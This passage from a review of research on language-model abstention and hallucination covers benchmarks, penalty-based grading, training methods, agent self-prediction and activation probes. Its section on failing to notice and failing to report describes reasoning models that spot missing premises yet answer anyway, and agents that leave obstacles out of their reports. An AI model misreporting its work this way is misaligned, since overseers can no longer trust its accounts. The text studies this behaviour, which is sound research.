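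| A missing or false premise | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | No, because every part of the question is familiar |
| A task beyond the model's skill | A software bug that the model cannot fix | No, because the model may have trained on many similar bugs |

Invented things are mostly near unknowns. Airlines, trains and crashes all appear in the training text, and only the combination is new.

A question with a missing premise is more like a tank seen from an angle that makes it look like another vehicle. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one right answer for the country and another for the American state. A model can't learn which one the user meant from more training, but it can find out by asking, just as another view might identify the tank.

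Familiarity scores are of little use for detecting unanswerable questions that closely resemble answerable ones. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 test questions in which they matched unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning. For example, they matched a question about tiger eggs with one about the number of cubs in a litter. The two groups overlap heavily when plotted by meaning, so a detector that measured distance from ordinary questions could hardly separate them.

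A task beyond the model's skill may also look ordinary, so the model can decline it only by predicting its own failure. Radar tests by Rainey and colleagues showed that this is a separate problem from detecting outliers, since their networks correctly classified many of the images that the detector had flagged.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It combines 20 collections of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. These cover unknown answers, false premises, events after the end of training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary problems, which removed the numbers the model needed.

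Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so they also checked whether abstentions were appropriate and found that most were. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

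The 20 models tested did very well on some sets of questions and very badly on others. Some abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on medical questions that left out necessary details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average scores, although larger models usually answer more questions correctly. Vaze and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more accurate image recognizers were also better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

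Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, and developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were made from, so differences in size or original training data can't explain the results. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training targets. When a problem lacked necessary numbers, the models often made them up and used them to solve it.

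The reward seems a more likely cause than the length of the reasoning. In a separate series of models saved at each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. In one reasoning model, longer reasoning raised accuracy while abstention stayed flat on one collection and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern.

A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain when they should, with little increase in inappropriate abstentions. The tests used older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the scores do not describe current systems. The comparison between reasoning models and the models they were built from should stay relevant longer, though it covers only two pairs.

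### Concepts that do not exist

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested the situation closest to an unknown class. They recombined parts of real names and technical terms into 62,411 plausible concepts, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any model that describes such a concept is making something up, so testers do not need to know a correct answer.

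The table shows how often models failed to abstain on invented technical terms, depending on what the user asked.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
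| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

How often a model abstains can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain on only 6% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but on 42% when asked what they meant. It can therefore often recognize that a term is unfamiliar, yet still answer a question that assumes the term is real. A test that asked only whether terms exist would greatly overestimate how well the model abstains in ordinary use.

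Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four questions. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model failed to abstain on the meaning of 51% of terms, versus 26% for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-OSS did better with more reasoning, which suggests that long reasoning is not harmful in itself.

Extra training in a field did not reliably help a model recognize invented terms from that field. A legal model built from Mistral 7B described 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original Mistral 7B. Compared with the models they were built from, one medical model did worse and another did much better. A specialist model may describe more real terms correctly and still be more likely to explain a false one.

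To test whether these results apply to real concepts, Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which had at most 15 matches in the document collection, and common ones, which had at least 500. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare concepts, but at only 0.306 with those for common ones.

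This makes invented concepts a useful stand-in for rare diseases or obscure legal terms, where correct answers are hard to check. But it also suggests that the models respond more to how rare a concept is than to whether it exists. If so, making a model cautious enough to reject invented diseases will also make it decline questions about real but rare ones. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

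Counting abstentions can also overstate how well a model recognizes its limits. Jung and Gonen examined 64 responses that the judge had counted as abstentions, and 11 of them contained false claims about something else. One model denied knowing of the Delta Air train crash, then described a train derailment near Atlanta airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots abstain when asked about invented terms, since a search for such a term finds nothing. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues got less encouraging results on other unanswerable questions. Access to search raised the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions from 56% to 69%, but their abstention on unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped by more than half.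 The other eight lost only about 2.5 percentage points on average. When a question lacked context that only the user could supply, the models abstained just 28% of the time without search and 22% with it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attribute hallucinations to the way developers grade models. They begin with the errors a model makes before anyone trains it to be helpful. Many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has learned the statistics of the text well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

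The calculation uses an estimate from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear only once in a random sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The number of birthdays that appear once in the training text therefore provides an estimate of how many others the text has missed. A larger collection of text reduces the share that appear once but does not eliminate it, since there are always more obscure people.

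A model could still respond to these gaps by abstaining, but the grading on most tests discourages this. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 10% confident expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer containing invented facts.

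They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn zero, but a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Suppose the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering is worthwhile if its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives

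$$p(1-t) > t(1-p)$$

The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

When *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives it as 2; its own formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

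This is Chow's rule from the first section in a different form. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point (*R*) and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − *t*) points (*E*). *R*/*E* is therefore 1 − *t*, and Chow's cut-off of 1 − *R*/*E* equals *t*.

The rule also relies on Chow's assumption that the probabilities are correct. A model that is 80% confident but right only half the time would answer at *t* = 0.75 and lose an average of one point per question. Penalties give developers a reason to fix such overconfidence, but they do not provide the missing knowledge. They also cannot reward a model for spotting false premises if every question in the test has an answer. The argument about the incentive to guess is convincing, but a better incentive may not be enough for every kind of unanswerable question.

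### Current scores when wrong answers cost points

AA-Omniscience, a widely reported test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. It consists of difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a correct one adds, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

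Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported that only three leading models scored above zero when the test came out. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly. When it did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time. This works out to wrong answers on about 49% of all questions and a net score (correct minus wrong) of about −10.

Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so these scores understate the progress since 2025. On the older questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

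The top models reach their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to only 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. The table shows how the same answers would score under other penalties.

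| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is ahead when answers are graded only as right or wrong, but Gemini 4 Carbon is far ahead when a wrong answer loses three points. The last column is hypothetical, because a model told about the larger penalty might decline to answer more often. Even so, the ranking depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized, and accuracy alone does not show this.

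The rate of wrong answers among missed questions can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model can get a very low rate by declining almost everything. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but it is not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, though such a tiny model could hardly have known many of the answers.

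These scores show that some current models are good at declining to answer obscure factual questions. They don't measure how the models respond to invented concepts or missing premises, because every question in the test has an answer.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the same incentive into training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an amount *c* in between for a safe alternative such as abstaining. Attempting a problem then has a higher expected reward than the safe alternative only if the chance of success is above *c*, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *c* in place of *t*.

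This simple reward often failed. Suppose a model can solve 20% of problems at the start of training and receives 0.4 for abstaining. Abstaining on everything earns twice as much as attempting everything, so the model may learn to abstain every time. Once it almost never attempts a problem, it hardly ever gets a reward for success, so training does very little to make it try again. One of the small models ended up abstaining on every problem in its training set.

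The proposed fix, called GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes:

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log P(\text{no error})$$

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that almost never succeeds therefore still gets a strong push to attempt more problems, and one that almost always errs gets a strong push to abstain.

On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when told to always attempt an answer, and 8.9% of the time when told to be careful (*c* = 0.8). Its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points from at most 21%, so it lost roughly one in seven of its correct answers. When told to be careful, it abstained on more than 70% of the problems, most of which it would have got wrong.

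Some of this caution carried over to unfamiliar questions. Arora and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics and then tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes questions about history, medicine and moral dilemmas. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains with the share of its abstentions that are appropriate, was 0.677 at the most careful setting and 0.472 at a more optimistic one. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.590. The comparison is encouraging but confounded, because the two models had different training and the careful one was also told not to guess.

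A much smaller intervention worked well for problems with missing premises. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, gave a frozen copy of a model two sentences telling it to answer if it could and otherwise abstain. They then trained the original model, without those sentences, to imitate the copy's word choices. The training needed no correct answer and took ten updates on a single problem, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial rate. The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

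| Version of the model | Unanswerable questions: abstained | Answerable questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Original, with the two sentences | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |

Training on the payphone problem had a cost of 3.5 percentage points on answerable questions, while the two sentences alone had almost none. A model used mainly for answerable questions might therefore be better off with the instruction. If a fraction *u* of questions are unanswerable and all errors count equally, the trained version beats the prompted one when

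$$11.3\,u > 3.2\,(1-u)$$

which means when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. If a wrong answer to an unanswerable question does more harm than a needless abstention, that break-even point is lower.

The improvement extended from arithmetic to history and graduate-level science. But the test questions, like the payphone problem, lacked information needed for an answer. The results therefore show transfer to new subjects more than to new kinds of limit, and the tests did not include invented concepts or obscure facts. The improvement also depended on the choice of problem. Li and Gu tried six other problems, one at a time, and overall accuracy ranged from 67% to 84%, compared with 87% for the payphone problem. The original model scored 67%, so the worst choices had little or no effect.

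Another approach leaves the model unchanged and monitors its written reasoning. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stops the model when they become too frequent. One version of the method sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using only well-posed problems, so that it stops the model on at most a chosen share of them, such as 5%. As usual with conformal prediction, the guarantee does not limit how many unanswerable questions get through.

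### Agents that predict their own success

Agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, editing code and running commands. An agent that starts a task it can't complete can waste hours of work or damage a system, so it would help if agents could predict which tasks they will fail.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident on average, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing these tasks from the ones they couldn't solve, although successive Claude models did improve.

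In a second experiment, the models received nine work contracts in a row. A model could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure, the same incentive as grading with *t* = 0.5. A model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

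The models' choices largely made sense given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. Feedback helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profit rose. It mainly became more reluctant to accept, rather than better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a later study by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), used longer tasks and more recent models. The researchers ran three coding agents on 100 software problems that required substantial changes. A second agent built on the same model then estimated how likely it was that the attempt had succeeded. AUROC here means the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.

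| Model | Average estimate after seeing the solution | Actual success | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

If Gemini 3 Pro had used its average estimate of 77% for every task at *t* = 0.75, it would have gone ahead each time and lost about 2.1 points per task. Its estimates after seeing the solution had an AUROC of 0.51, so they barely distinguished attempts that had worked from those that hadn't.

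All three models had a lower AUROC after seeing a finished solution than before the attempt. Each difference on its own could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, an agent gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the code, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

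The reviewers could read files but could not run tests, as programmers normally do. The results therefore measure judgement without the most useful evidence, and an agent with good tests could do much better. But many tasks outside programming have no such tests.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for successes and failures by nearly the same amount, so the model became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction improved the accuracy of its average estimates more than the instruction did, but such a correction can't improve AUROC because it leaves the order of the tasks unchanged. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more for failures than for successes, though the sample was too small to be sure the effect was real.

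The two studies had different results for how confidence changes during a task. Barkan and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success after every step, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent review the work in progress, and the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The models, tasks and procedures all differed, so the cause of the difference in results is unclear. The drop in Claude's estimates was no use for predicting failure, because it was slightly larger on tasks that Claude went on to solve.

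Asking several models does not solve the problem either. In the later study, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models made many of the same mistakes, as did the radar networks that Flynn and colleagues trained on the same imperfect simulation.

### Failing to notice and failing to report

An agent that reports a failed task as a success may have missed the problem, or it may have found the problem and not reported it. These two failures need different remedies.

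When models fail to abstain on questions with missing premises, they have often detected the problem but don't report it in their answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Li and Gu found that when a 4-billion-parameter model explicitly identified a missing premise in its reasoning, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models often detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

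This would explain why two sentences of instruction, or ten updates on one problem, can have such a large effect. The model can often identify missing information already, so they only have to change what it does next. After Li and Gu's training, the model ignored its own diagnosis just over a tenth as often as before.

The coding agents seem to have missed their errors rather than concealed them. Their estimates were similar for successes and failures, and instructing GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs did not reveal hidden knowledge of which attempts had failed. Rewarding honesty would not help much, since an agent cannot report a problem it has not found. Better tests or more capable reviewers would help more.

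More recent agents still leave problems out of their reports. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the agents had often detected the obstacles but left them out of their reports.

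## Experiments on the signals inside language models

A language model's internal calculations may differ between made-up and correct answers. If they do, engineers could detect the difference and block made-up answers without relying on what the model writes. Researchers have found some signals that respond to unfamiliar names and others that affect whether a model declines to answer, but these signals are much less reliable for judging whether an answer is correct.

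### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the network updates the list. The model uses the final list for the last token to choose the next token. Anthropic compares its tools for studying these numbers to a microscope.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers record the model's activations on questions it answers correctly and questions it gets wrong, then train the probe to tell the two apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels for right and wrong answers, that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, often correspond to something people can name, such as a sport or an expression of doubt.

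Probes and features can show that certain activations accompany unfamiliar questions, but not that they affect the answer. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running, a method known as steering. They often start by averaging the activations for two groups of prompts, such as unanswerable and answerable questions, and subtracting one average from the other. The difference is a direction *v*, and they add some multiple α of it to the activations *h*:

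$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 5) for unanswerable questions and (2, 1) for answerable ones. The direction would be (0, 4). Adding half of it to (2, 1) gives (2, 3), which is midway between the two averages. A negative α moves the activations the other way.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on one group than the other in each category, then chose the features whose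 smallest difference across the four categories was largest.

The best features could detect small changes to a name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered names are near unknowns, so these examples are encouraging. The features for unknown names were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

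Steering showed that the features affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model's chat version declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had only a slight effect on average, although in one example the model made up facts about a player who did not exist. All these effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

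The researchers found the features in the version of Gemma that came before chat training, so later training to decline questions seems to have built on an existing distinction. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also weakened the network's attention to the name, which later layers normally use to retrieve facts about the named entity.

### How a half-familiar name produces a false answer

In 2025, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to apologize for not knowing are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes when asked the same question about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named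 a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The model also gave a false answer without intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the features that lead to an apology. The model declined once the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without intervention.

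This is much like the image network that accepted dogs because they shared features with cats, a weakness that the familiarity hypothesis predicts. The question about Karpathy shared a name with questions the model could answer. However, an image classifier names a class by default, while in this account Claude declines by default. That should help with completely unfamiliar names, but not when a familiar name switches the default off.

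The account is probably incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the natural activations. The evidence is also limited to a few prompts studied in detail.

### Wrong answers based on familiar associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this weakness on 12,293 factual prompts, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as based on an association. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears near the city's name.

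Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 wrong ones based on associations, and 7,381 other wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC of different signals for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Other wrong answers | Wrong answers based on associations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
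| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Views of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The sorting method used attention, which partly explains the contrast in the attention row, but the other signals show the same pattern. Page views, in the last row, don't use the model at all, yet they detected ordinary errors almost as well as the probes did. Much of what the probes pick up may therefore be how well known the subject is. This agrees with Jung and Gonen's finding that models respond to invented concepts much as they do to rare real ones.

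Probes may therefore look better on questions about obscure subjects than on questions about popular ones, which people ask most. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were ordinary errors and 1% were errors based on associations. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associations caused nearly 30% of the errors.

After Llama was trained to decline using 1,000 ordinary errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those where associations had led to a wrong answer. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to distinguish errors based on associations from correct answers.

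### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined whether a model's confidence determines when it abstains. Their experiment at Google DeepMind had four phases:

1. Models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. The researchers measured confidence from the probability of the chosen option and, separately, by asking the model for a rating.
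2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence on 500 of the questions.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions in the second phase. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question did. Abstaining reduced correct answers from 637 to 300 and wrong ones from 363 to 134, so GPT-4o lost 337 correct answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least 1.5 times as much as giving a correct one. The prompt may have caused some of the abstentions, since it included advice to be cautious and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every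 question had one.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues compared activations from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence and a quarter from changes in how the model acted on its confidence. This is strong evidence that the confidence signal helps to cause abstention.

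But the signal was a poor guide to which answers to withhold. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies that the additional answers were right about half the time. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered had an AUROC of only 0.59 for separating right from wrong answers, similar to the 0.62 for the answer's probability. GPT-4o's probabilities were much more informative, with an AUROC of 0.90, but the option to abstain raised its accuracy on answered questions only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

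The fourth phase is relevant to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a confidence threshold in each question. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did so far too readily. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

### Why models answer unanswerable questions

Separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones may be easier than separating right answers from wrong ones. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its unanswerable questions had no known answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a missing document. Before the model wrote anything, the study compared the model's highest raw score for a word that would start an answer with its highest raw score for a word that would start an abstention. The higher score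 matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. The lowest value, 0.64, came from Llama 3B on passages designed to make unanswerable questions look answerable. But the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41%, depending on the model).

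To find the parts of the network responsible for answering or abstaining, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each part. They trained the dials to favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. They then repeated the training twice, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. The parts that resisted the pressure, typically about 5% of the network's parts, made up the "commit-abstain circuit". Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

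Strengthening the later parts had much the same effect as a stricter threshold. At moderate strengths, models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). They still gave some false answers even when the researchers made these parts a thousand times as strong.

Training a small network on the parts' individual contributions worked better. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4%, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. This is the best evidence that a model can give a false answer while its activations contain a usable warning. The network needed labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions to learn to detect that warning.

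### Does the signal mean "unfamiliar" or "withhold"?

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a signal shared by three kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and those with false premises. They calculated a direction for each kind, then extracted the component that the three directions had most in common. It accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined strength, compared with 33% if the directions had been unrelated. The three kinds of question therefore share much of their signal, but each also has a signal of its own.

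Next, they steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B in this shared direction on four new sets of 50 prompts. The table gives the range of abstention rates across the three models.

| Prompts | No steering | Shared direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective questions | 20–24% | 92–98% | 18–34% |
| Ambiguous questions | 0–14% | 88–92% | 12–16% |
| Recent or changing facts | 2–44% | 94–96% | 8–48% |
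| Small talk | 8–14% | 64–90% | 4–10% |

The shared direction generalized well to new kinds of unanswerable question, but it also made the models decline to chat. After steering, Llama responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by objecting that there was no earlier conversation or context. Qwen had the lowest abstention rate on small talk, at 64%, but this understates the problem because 13 of its 50 replies were malformed and counted as failures to abstain. Qwen abstained in 86% of the other 37.

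A greeting is familiar and does not ask for a fact the model might lack, so the direction seems to make a model withhold an answer whether or not the input is unfamiliar. The model can also give false reasons for withholding it. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama said there was no record of such a person, although Cleopatra had children with both.

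However, steering shows what a signal causes but not what normally activates it. It would be better to measure how active the direction is during small talk without steering, and Lim and colleagues leave what it represents to later work. The push was also large in Llama and Qwen, at 65% of the usual size of the activations. In Gemma it was only 5%, but Gemma still abstained on 86% of the small talk, so a large push is unlikely to fully explain the abstentions.

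There is better evidence that the features found by Ferrando and colleagues mean "unfamiliar", at least for names, because they were active on unknown names without any steering. Models probably have some features that respond to unfamiliar names and others, later in the network, that make the model abstain, as in Anthropic's account of Claude. The difference matters for catching false answers because a "withhold" signal mostly predicts whether the model is about to abstain, so it will tend to be weak when the model should abstain but doesn't.

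### Probes on new subjects

An open-domain model may receive questions about any subject, so a probe is much more useful if it works on subjects it was not trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on small sets of neurons to predict wrong answers in one of six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one.

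Some classifiers did worse than chance on a new subject. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so the neurons that indicated errors in code tended to indicate correct moral judgements. The best transfer was between law and science, with averages of 0.70 and 0.72 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects involve structured reasoning, but it may also be because both tests were multiple choice. The tasks differed in format as well as subject, from recalling a fact to judging the tone of financial news, so some of the failures may be due to format.

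Probes do better when the new questions resemble the ones they were trained on. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on one collection of general-knowledge questions and tested them on two others. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on one collection and tested them on another, using collections that differ more. The table compares AUROC on the training collection and on new material.

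| Study | Models | Same collection or subject | New collection or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalizable Probes*, best type of probe on the training collection | Three, 2–3 billion parameters | 0.76–0.81 | 0.57–0.74 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Five, 3–8 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| *The Confidence Manifold*, hardest transfer | Eight, including GPT-2 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.18–0.47 |

The models still contained a signal despite the failures in the last row. A probe retrained on the new collection had an AUROC of 0.99, but its direction was almost at right angles to the old probe's. Lee and Kang's image classifiers failed for the same geometric reason. *The Confidence Manifold* recommends training on several collections at once so that the probe depends less on any one of them.

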